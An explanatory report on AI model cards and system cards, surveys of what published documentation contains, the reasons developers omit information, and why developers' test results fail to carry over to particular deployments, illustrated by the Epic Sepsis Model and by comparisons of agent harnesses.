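# The limits of AI model documentation and of developers' responsibility for unforeseen deployments

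## What model cards and system cards are, and who uses them

A model card is a document that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and describes what the model is for, how its developer tested it and which failures the developer knows about. The model's behaviour comes from numerical parameters that training adjusts on example data, not from rules written by hand, so a buyer cannot find the rules by reading the code. A system card is a longer document that covers a model together with the safeguards and product around it. Developers of the most capable models now usually publish one with each release.

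Developers write model cards and system cards to inform people who had no part in training the model, but they do so before they know who all of those people will be. A hospital or police force may later use the model for a purpose, or in conditions, that the developer never considered. It is then unclear how far the document still applies and who is responsible for the result.

### The model card and its nine parts

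*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. Eight of the nine authors were at Google. The group presented the paper at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019, so many writers date the format to that year.

Mitchell and colleagues complained that people choosing a model had no way to learn about its systematic errors before using it. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. These faults were discovered only after the products were on the market. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, already supplied datasheets giving a part's performance under different test conditions.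 Mitchell and colleagues also pointed to car safety, where testers began using crash dummies with typical female proportions only once accident data had revealed that a side-on collision was likelier to cause a serious head injury in a woman than in a man. The format's main requirement is therefore that developers report results separately for different groups and conditions, because a single average can hide a serious failure.

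The card has nine parts. The entries below belong to an invented model that scores patients' messages to a clinic by urgency.

| Part | Entry in the invented card |
|---|---|
| Model details | Text classifier, version 1.2, March 2026, free licence, address for questions |
| Intended use | Helping staff at general clinics choose the order in which they read messages. Out of scope: emergency lines; messages under ten words |
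| Factors | Likely to matter: age, sex, first language, typed or dictated text. Tested: age and sex |
| Metrics | Share of urgent messages missed; share of routine messages wrongly flagged; threshold 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | 8,000 English messages from four city clinics, with urgency labels from nurses |
| Training data | 200,000 private messages from the same clinics; only the mix of ages and sexes disclosed |
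| Quantitative analyses | Urgent messages missed: 6% overall, 4% for patients under 65, 11% for patients of 65 and over, 15% for men of 65 and over |
| Ethical considerations | A missed message can delay care |
| Caveats and recommendations | No tests on dictated or translated messages |

The model details let readers match a known bug to the right version, and knowing who built the model helps them spot conflicts of interest. Under intended use, the developer names the purposes and users it had in mind, as broadly or narrowly as it likes. The same section lists out-of-scope uses, which the developer advises against or excludes. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from warning labels on food and toys. They asked developers to think of technologies that people might confuse with the model and related settings where people might try it, so the list includes only uses that somebody foresaw.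 One of their sample warnings rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Factors are things that might change how well the model works, including groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, such as a camera and its lens, and the surroundings, such as poor light. The developer lists the factors it expects to matter, then the ones it tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. The difference is large in the invented card, where the developer tested neither first language nor dictation, though both probably matter.

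The metrics section covers which errors the developer counted and, if the model produces a score, the threshold at which the score becomes a decision. People can reasonably disagree about which errors matter most. The operator of a surveillance system may care most about missed faces, while the people under surveillance may care most about false matches. Mitchell and colleagues advised developers to report all the error rates and explain which they prioritized.

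"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for public evaluation datasets that include difficult cases as well as typical ones. It is more lenient about training data, which a company may regard as proprietary, and accepts basic facts about its make-up. The quantitative analyses then give results by single factor and by combinations of factors. Combinations can reveal problems that the overall results don't show. The invented model, for example, misses 6% of urgent messages overall but 15% of those from older men. Under ethical considerations, the developer describes possible harms and who might suffer them, or records that it looked and could not tell. The last part covers any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data and further tests that are needed.

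Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards themselves, the first for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses included finding smiling photos automatically and describing pictures to blind people. They ruled out using it to detect emotion, since the people who labelled the training pictures had judged only physical appearance. They listed race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity as factors that might matter, but their dataset of celebrity photographs allowed them to test only age and gender. When the model classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The second card covered two versions of a classifier from the company Jigsaw that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed more evenly. A card for version 1 would have misled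 users of version 5, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with each release.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's value depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and doubts that standard rules could soon prevent misleading cards. It recommends using outside audits and adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model fail, alongside the card.

They intended cards for engineers, rival developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and the people affected by a model's outputs, who might use a card to seek a remedy. *Model Cards Revisited*, by Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), describes a narrower readership. On Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code, the same engineers often publish their own models and build other people's models into their systems, so the writers and readers of cards largely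 belong to one profession. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. That seems right for the invented clinic, whose patients may not know that a model ranks their messages.

### From model cards to system cards

A model by itself turns an input, such as a message, into an output, such as a score. A system includes everything that makes the output usable, such as the screen where a nurse sees the score, the software that feeds messages in, any filters, and the people who watch for errors. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the common comparison of a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. Two systems built on the same model can differ a good deal in safety, as can two cars with the same engine.

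The same authors, who work at the software company Red Hat, credit Meta with formalising the system card. By their account, Meta argued that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so documenting the model alone is not enough. Meta later published 22 system cards explaining to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Puhlfürß and colleagues note that IBM's "fact sheets" also cover the whole system.

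OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for a different document, which they publish with a new model. It consists mostly of test results on the model's abilities, dangers and safeguards. The terms are used loosely, and the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls the same document both a system card and a model card.

That document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, appeared on 1 September 2026 and is 212 pages long. The longest chapter, at 49 pages, covers alignment, which is roughly whether the model behaves as its developer intends and stays honest under pressure. There are 40 pages on capabilities, 31 on the most serious risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, and 27 on the model's welfare. The remaining chapters mainly cover cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, and the model's safety when it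 acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools.

The system card covers conditions of use in one section that fills less than half of page 12. One sentence refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy, a separate document that lists prohibited uses and the requirements for high-risk ones. The rest of the section covers regulatory compliance and contact details. Other parts of the card are useful to deployers, including two pages of healthcare results and a remark that output quality varies by language. But the card has no equivalent of a model card's intended-use section, which names purposes, users and exclusions. Most of the card addresses whether the model is safe to release, rather than whether it suits a particular use, which is what a clinic choosing software needs to know.

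The card illustrates the difference between a model and a system unusually well. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, or parameters, but different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can get Mythos with looser safeguards. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service, where a standing set of safety instructions accompanies every conversation. A business that builds on the same model without those instructions cannot count on the improvement.

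The card for the preceding Fable and Mythos models was even longer, at 319 pages according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These documents date quickly. By November 2026, Anthropic had replaced the 5.1 models with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which have their own system card. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, and the additions included a warning that the model may not be reliable across settings even if no failures have been observed.

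Google still uses the older name, "model card", and a shorter format. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, describes model cards on its *Model cards* page as simple, structured overviews of how a model was designed and evaluated. The headings resemble those in the 2018 paper, but the entries have become very broad. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* lists the intended users as "users, developers, and enterprises", and its suggested uses range from coding to enterprise processes lasting several weeks. Readers have to consult an earlier model's card for limitations and acceptable use. The breadth is understandable because Gemini is a general-purpose model that can do many different tasks and go into many different products, but it means the intended-use entry excludes almost nothing.

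### From release to a decision about a person

A model usually passes through other organisations between its developer and the people it affects. In the case of the urgency model, the developer is the company that trains it and publishes it with its card. A software firm, the integrator, downloads the model and builds it into a messaging product for clinics. The firm adds a step that translates foreign-language messages into English and, to save computing costs, passes only the first 500 characters to the model.

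A rural clinic buys the product and uses it to sort its inbox. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Many of its patients are farm workers who speak Portuguese and dictate messages into their phones. One Friday evening, a man of 70 sends a long message that thanks the doctor for his last appointment and mentions only at the end that his leg has swollen up. The product translates the message but cuts off the ending, and the model gives the rest a low score. A nurse who works down the list from the top reaches it on Monday. The patient is the affected person. He bears the result of the decision, though he didn't choose the product or the model and has no contract with either company.

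One organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic develops Claude and also runs claude.ai, and a hospital with its own engineers might download a model and be both integrator and deployer. Legislators define the roles differently, and EU law, for instance, calls a model's developer its provider. In the clinic's case, though, the knowledge is split among three parties. The developer knows how it tested the model, the integrator knows about the 500-character limit, and the clinic knows its patients.

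### Three kinds of unforeseen deployment

An unforeseen deployment is a use, or conditions of use, that the developer did not anticipate when it wrote the documentation. It can arise in three ways.

Sometimes a model is used for a purpose its developer didn't anticipate. Suppose an insurer runs the urgency model over its customers' emails to guess who will soon make an expensive claim. The card doesn't mention this use, but that doesn't mean the use is safe. Because the model is narrow, a careful reader can at least see that predicting insurance claims has nothing to do with sorting a clinic's inbox. It is harder to tell whether the insurer's use falls outside the intended uses of a general-purpose model when those include "enterprise workflows".

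In other cases the developer foresaw the purpose, but nobody tested the model under the conditions of the deployment. The rural clinic is using the model for a purpose listed in the card's intended-use entry, but the developer tested it on English messages from city clinics. Finding smiling photos is likewise an intended use of the smile detector, but tests on celebrity pictures don't show how well it would work on a family's dim snapshots. Such cases are easy to miss because nobody has broken a rule or ignored a warning. The card can still help if the deployer compares the factors it lists as likely to matter with the factors tested, but only for factors the developer thought of.

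The remaining possibility is that an integrator changes the system. With translation and the 500-character limit, the model receives different text from what the developer tested. Even if one of the original four city clinics bought the product, the error rates in the card would no longer describe what its staff could expect. The developer could not have measured the effect before release, because the product did not yet exist. The clinic may not notice the change, because the nurse's screen might not show that the end of a message is missing. Only the integrator is sure to know about the change, but it does not write the model card.

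## What published model documentation contains and omits

Unlike the card for the invented urgency model, most real cards do not have an entry under every heading. Researchers have surveyed published documentation several times since 2022, mostly on Hugging Face, and have repeatedly found that developers describe how they built a model far more often than where it fails.

### Which sections developers fill in

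*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the first large count of model cards, used data from October 2022. It covered 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 32,111, or 43%, had cards. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. Liang and colleagues used keywords to check which of the usual sections each card contained. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were longer, averaging 521 words against 191 overall, but 53 of them had no evaluation section and 61 had no limitations section.

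The sections that did exist often gave little detail. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the format to break down such averages. Only 8% of the sections on uses covered misuse or unsuitable uses.

By July 2024 the number of cards had grown to 461,181. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues found that 64,116 of them, or 14%, had a section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or out-of-scope uses. In 52,983 of those, the developer had left Hugging Face's default template text unchanged, which is only a prompt to describe the risks. Others referred readers to a different card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained actual risk information, compared with 4,179 cards, or 13%, in the 2022 collection.

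Many of the newer cards probably belong to experiments and minor variants that no hospital would consider, so the cards for popular models matter more to a deployer. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) reports that 993 of the 1,000 most popular models on the site had cards. Of the 926 cards in English, only 231 contained at least 1,000 words of description. Length is a crude measure, but a card with nine proper sections is unlikely to be very short.

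*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gives a more favourable account, reporting evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. The difference from the 15% in 2022 is probably due more to the choice of cards than to three years of progress. Mamirov and colleagues wanted cards that covered different kinds and sizes of model, whereas Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site. Both groups still found the same imbalance. In the 2025 sample, developers usually documented architecture and computing needs in detail, but often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations without much detail.

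Good model cards also have gaps. Puhlfürß and colleagues checked ten cards against 43 requirements drawn mainly from ethics guidelines: five cards that earlier researchers had praised and five for models then trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate after release, which a clinic planning to use it for several years would want to know.

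Published information can also be hard to find. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across their 100 cards, including 97 for usage information. A deployer comparing three models may have to read all three cards in full to learn whether one lacks a warning or has it under an unexpected heading.

### An experiment with fuller cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards affect downloads. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of 100 words or fewer, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was roughly 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. To account for changes that affected the whole site, they used a control group of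 92 similar models whose cards stayed the same.

In the batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but that explanation is weak because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads. Fuller cards may attract some users, but the study included too few models to be sure.

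Downloads measure popularity. A card that worked well might persuade someone not to download a model unsuited to their needs, and that would have counted as a failure in the experiment. The experiment is more informative about how long cards take to write, since someone other than the developers wrote 42 usable cards in about 28 hours.

### The risks that developers write down

Rao and colleagues then compared the risks in model cards with the contents of the MIT Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database. The repository contains 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks. The database records 869 cases, mostly known from news reports, in which AI systems caused harm or failed. The team used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards, and sorted all three collections into the same categories.

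| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic output and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

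Developers mostly document faults they can observe while building and testing a model, and those faults account for about half of recorded incidents. Their entries can be precise, such as a warning about texts longer than 128 tokens. They write much less about what people might do with a model that works. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the incidents, almost four times the share of developers' entries that covers malicious use of any kind.

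One developer of a text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. Criminals have since used fake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The entry covers that scheme in a sense, but it also covers many others and is too broad for a deployer to act on. Other entries were even vaguer, including "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion".

The incident database is not a fair sample of harm, because journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a model that slowly gets worse at sorting messages. Most models on Hugging Face handle language, while the incidents involve AI of every kind, including warehouse robots. The categories also overlap, and GPT-4o's classifications matched those of human coders on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Still, the gap between the percentages for malicious use is too wide for classification errors to explain easily.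 Rao and colleagues attribute it to human behaviour being harder for developers to predict than software failures.

### What the largest companies disclose about use

Hugging Face hosts the work of hobbyists as well as companies. The best evidence on the companies with the most resources is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). "Foundation model" is its term for what this report calls a general-purpose model. The index scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had made public on its flagship model. Seven companies completed their own reports, and the research team compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored every answer, and the companies could then object.

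The average score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that drop reflects a harder test, since the index's team rewrote most of the questions and kept only nine unchanged. But some companies also withdrew information they had once published. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary page from Stanford CRFM, which helped create the index.

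Thirty-six of the questions concern what happens downstream, meaning after the developer releases the model. The main groups had these average scores:

| Topic | Example of what the index asks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for downstream companies | Protections that the developer offers or recommends | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | 69% |
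| Model behaviour policy | What the model should and should not do | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | Reports of misuse and security incidents | 43% |
| Impact | Main products, businesses and governments using the model | 29% |
| Usage data | Amount of use, by purpose and country | 25% |

Companies readily publish instructions for customers but rarely report how customers use their models. All 13 companies disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit, though none gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. A hospital can find out from these documents whether a developer allows medical use, but usually not whether another hospital has tried it or what happened.

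A developer can score well on usage data without knowing how its models are used. IBM and the business software company Writer scored highest in this area, yet both said that they lack information from deployers about how much their models are used and for what. Wan and colleagues award the point when a company admits that it lacks information and names the party that holds it. This is a sensible rule for an index of openness, but a score earned this way doesn't show a deployer how the models are actually used.

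Scores also depend heavily on what the scorers value. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to grade the public documentation of 50 models. xAI scored around 80%, among the best, but tied for last place in the index with 14 points. The two groups may have looked at different xAI models, but they also used different criteria. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks such as help with weapons, and only 10% to intended use, so a developer could score 90% without naming any purpose or user for its model.

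### Documents that fall behind their models

An accurate card describes one version of a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, add a filter or store its parameters less precisely to save money, without changing the product's name. If the urgency model ran on its developer's servers, the developer could replace version 1.2 while the clinic's software went on sending messages as before. The error rates in the card would then describe a model the clinic no longer used.

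Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid part of this problem because a downloaded copy stays the same. But developers often publish altered versions of existing models, and Rao and colleagues suspect that many of them reuse the original model's risk section. Compressing a model or training it further may make it fail in new ways, which the reused section would not describe.

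Mamirov and colleagues write that major updates rarely lead developers to revise their documentation, but they examined documents at a single point in time, so they did not measure how often this happens. Wan and colleagues offer firmer evidence on what customers can learn about changes. All 13 companies publish a change log, which lists alterations, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI had no public versioning protocol explaining how they label versions and when they retire them. Without one, a deployer may struggle to tell which version it is using, and so which document applies.

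In 2024, Amazon stated that performance might change with new versions of its Titan models, and it promised customers notice and time to migrate. In 2025, it disclosed no versioning protocol for its Nova models, although its cloud service still labelled each model with its life-cycle stage.

Documents can also change while the model stays the same. A deployer that saved the first version of the GPT-6 Astra system card, for example, would have missed the reliability warning that OpenAI added later.

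### Why developers leave things out

Some of the gaps exist because gathering the information takes a lot of work, even though writing it up can be quick, as the 40-minute cards showed. To report errors among men of 65 and over, the urgency model's developer needs enough messages from these men, and needs nurses to label the messages. Someone then has to collect the results, and Mamirov and colleagues point out that engineers, safety staff and communications staff often work separately. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report.

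Developers also have legal reasons for caution. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks may make lawsuits from injured customers more likely, and that copyright cases discourage openness about training data. These are the researchers' inferences about the companies' incentives, but they fit the results. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Legal caution can also favour disclosure. Every company publishes terms of use, which help a developer in court by setting out how liability passes between developer, deployer and user.

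Commercial secrecy is the reason companies give most openly for omitting information. Anthropic described the missing information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions. Google declined to disclose information on 30, and argued in some cases that details of computing power and architecture would help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. That argument is plausible for details of how a leading model was built, but it is a poor reason to withhold error rates by language or age, which reveal little about those methods.

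These pressures do not affect every company equally. IBM scored 95 overall and answered every question about data, computing power and other inputs, which may be partly because it sells mainly to other businesses. The four companies that do so scored more than twice as high on average as those serving both businesses and consumers, perhaps because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and asks more questions before buying.

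### What a mandatory template could fix

If developers omit information because nobody requires it, a compulsory form is an obvious remedy. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 essential, machine-readable fields for all high-impact models. Standard fields would replace the 97 different names for usage information with one, and blank fields would be easy to spot.

Companies may also disclose facts they never thought to publish when asked specific questions. In 2024, when the index's organisers first asked companies to complete a standard report, the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Those that volunteered were probably already more open than the rest, so a compulsory report might yield less from reluctant companies.

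Hugging Face's template supplied the right headings, yet more than 50,000 cards still carried the default text in July 2024. A regulator might do better because it could reject unfinished cards, which Hugging Face did not do. But a developer who must write something can still write "makes mistakes". Wan and colleagues tightened their questions because companies had received credit in earlier editions for descriptions as empty as "text generation". A compulsory template therefore needs a reviewer with the knowledge and authority to reject useless answers. The EU now requires a public summary of training data in a set format, but Wan and colleagues finished scoring too early to see the requirement's effect.

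Software could do some of the work of writing model cards. Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 models from the research papers and files that accompanied them. Twenty-six cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. The team had picked models with unusually rich documentation, so the results would probably be worse for other models. The generated text resembled the originals least in sections that called for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Deployers need those sections most, and developers still have to think them through.

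A diligent developer could fix many omissions with what it already has. It could fill in blank headings, date each version, report results separately for groups in its test data, and name the conditions it never tested. It could also disclose how much the model's training data overlaps with the test questions, since a model may score well on questions that appeared in its training data. None of the 13 companies in the index discloses this overlap adequately. Filling other gaps would take money as well as effort. For example, the urgency model's developer could collect dictated messages and test the model on them.

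However diligent, that developer could not have learned before release about the integrator's 500-character limit or the rural clinic's Portuguese-speaking patients. After release, a company that runs its own chat service can study some of the use directly. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations with Claude. A developer whose customers run the model on their own computers may see none of the use. A template could require both companies to describe how their models perform for customers, but the company that can't see the use would have to guess or leave the answer blank.

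## Why test results do not carry over to a particular deployment

Even with a complete and accurate card, the rural clinic would not know how much harm to expect from the urgency model. The developer counted mistakes using its own test messages and set-up. The clinic receives different messages, runs a product that translates and shortens them, and cares far more about some mistakes than others.

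### What the developer measures and what the deployer needs

The headline figure in a card is usually an error rate, or an accuracy, which is 100% minus the error rate. As a formula, the error rate is

R = (1/n) × Σ wrong(s₀, xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the n cases in the developer's test set, and s₀ is the system as the developer configured it. The term wrong(s₀, xᵢ) equals 1 if the system makes a mistake on case i and 0 if it doesn't, so R is the number of mistakes divided by the number of cases. A deployer needs to know the expected harm per case:

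H = Σ p(x) × cost(s₁, x)

This sum runs over every kind of case x the deployer meets. Here p(x) is the share of cases of kind x, s₁ is the system the deployer actually runs, and cost(s₁, x) is the average harm when s₁ handles a case of that kind.

A model's error rate on a test set is a good guide to the harm it will do in a deployment only if the deployer's cases resemble the test set, the deployed system behaves like the tested one, and every mistake does the same amount of harm. A developer can calculate the error rate before release, but to calculate the expected harm it would need to know the deployer's cases, how the deployer will configure the system, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

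### Different cases

Separate results for different groups help a deployer whose mix of cases differs from the developer's. The invented card gives a miss rate of 4% for urgent messages from patients under 65 and 11% for those from older patients. If half of the rural clinic's urgent messages come from older patients, it can expect to miss about 7.5% of them, rather than the card's overall rate of 6%. But that calculation assumes the model handles older patients equally well in both places, which nobody has tested.

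The base rate, or share of cases that are positive, matters even if the model performs exactly as the card states. Suppose a classifier has 80% sensitivity, so it catches 80% of positive cases, and 90% specificity, so it raises no alarm on 90% of negative ones. Two deployers each run it on 1,000 cases.

| | 20% of cases positive | 2% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 200 | 20 |
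| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
| Negative cases | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 14% |

The last row is the share of alarms that are correct. For any base rate b, it equals (sensitivity × b) ÷ (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)). Most alarms are correct for the first deployer, while six out of seven are false for the second, only because negative cases are much more common there. Accuracy does not reflect this difference, since it is slightly higher for the second deployer (89.8%) than for the first (88%).

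### Different costs

Accuracy counts the second deployer's 4 missed cases and 98 false alarms equally, as 102 mistakes. Switching the classifier off would reduce the total to 20, all of them missed cases, so judged by accuracy alone, the deployer should switch it off.

Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The classifier prevents 16 missed cases but causes 98 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a missed case does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. For the first deployer, it prevents 160 missed cases and causes 80 false alarms, so it is worth having even if a missed case does only slightly more than half as much harm as a false alarm.

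If a model card reports misses and false alarms separately, a deployer can calculate the total harm from both, but has to estimate how much harm each error does. Even a separate miss rate counts a missed blood clot the same as a missed rash. False alarms may also do more harm as they accumulate, because staff who have checked many healthy patients start to ignore the alerts.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

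Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment makes survival more likely. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to predict it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

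Epic's information sheet reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was only 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case. Of the 843 cases the model caught, 660 had received timely antibiotics anyway.

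Michigan Medicine was using the model for its intended purpose, on the kind of patients Epic had in mind. The low base rate helps explain the false alarms but not the poor AUC, which does not depend on how common sepsis is. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap mainly to how a case of sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct on its own definition. But Epic had measured how well the model recognised sepsis around the time clinicians did, and hospitals wanted an earlier warning.

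Later work supports that explanation. Another Michigan team looked only at predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test they usually order when they already suspect infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model then gave higher scores to patients who developed sepsis than to those who didn't only 53% of the time, little better than chance. It had apparently been picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered.

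Epic objected that Wong, Otles and colleagues had skipped the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model, and had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that each health system must balance missed cases against false alarms "for each type of user". The statement describes the trade-off fairly and leaves the hospital to resolve it, but it is weaker as a defence of the model. Fierce Healthcare reports in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that Michigan Medicine had itself adopted this threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but increased the share of cases missed, which was already 67%, and changing the threshold does not affect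 the AUC.

Epic (2021) also pointed to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotic treatment and better patient outcomes. Both findings could be true. The benefit depends on what people do with the score, so a model that ranks patients poorly may still help in a hospital where staff respond well to its alerts.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a new definition of sepsis that matches the international consensus. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic began work on the revision in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. Hospitals can also adjust the new version using data from their own past patients.

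Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures held up reasonably well, but the results still varied a good deal between sites. The figures below compare the sites at the threshold where the model caught 60% of cases.

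| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The hospitals also could not have predicted their rates of false alarms from base rates alone. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alarms were correct, because the model was better there at recognising patients without sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model does better on infections that patients already have when they arrive than on those that develop during a long, complicated stay. All four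 sites had already adjusted the model to their own patients, which may explain some of the spread in thresholds but did not make the results uniform.

As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said the company's guidance to customers also recommends local validation, meaning a test by the deployer on its own data, users and settings.

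### Different configurations

The threshold was the main setting hospitals could choose for the first sepsis model. A language model working as an agent has a much more complicated configuration. The software around it, called a harness or scaffold, supplies instructions and tools, sets how much earlier text the model receives, reports errors and stops the run. A developer must choose a harness to test the model as an agent, and a deployer often uses a different one.

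*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at 36 in a harness called OpenHands but only 19 in a sparser one called PI. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. A company that chose Claude for its OpenHands results and then ran it in PI would have picked the weaker model for that harness. Chance could explain differences of a few tasks, but it is unlikely to explain Claude's drop from 36 to 19.

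The recorded runs show how a harness can waste a capable model's work. The harness PI sets no default time limit on commands, so in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks the agent waited for a final command that never finished. OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failed action, which stopped 48 runs in which the model Kimi K3 kept submitting edits without the required content. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had worked out a good design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

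Other researchers have found smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, and success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. Most of those differences could have been due to chance. The harness had a much larger effect on token use, with one using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. A deployer that pays by the token might care more about that than about the success rate.

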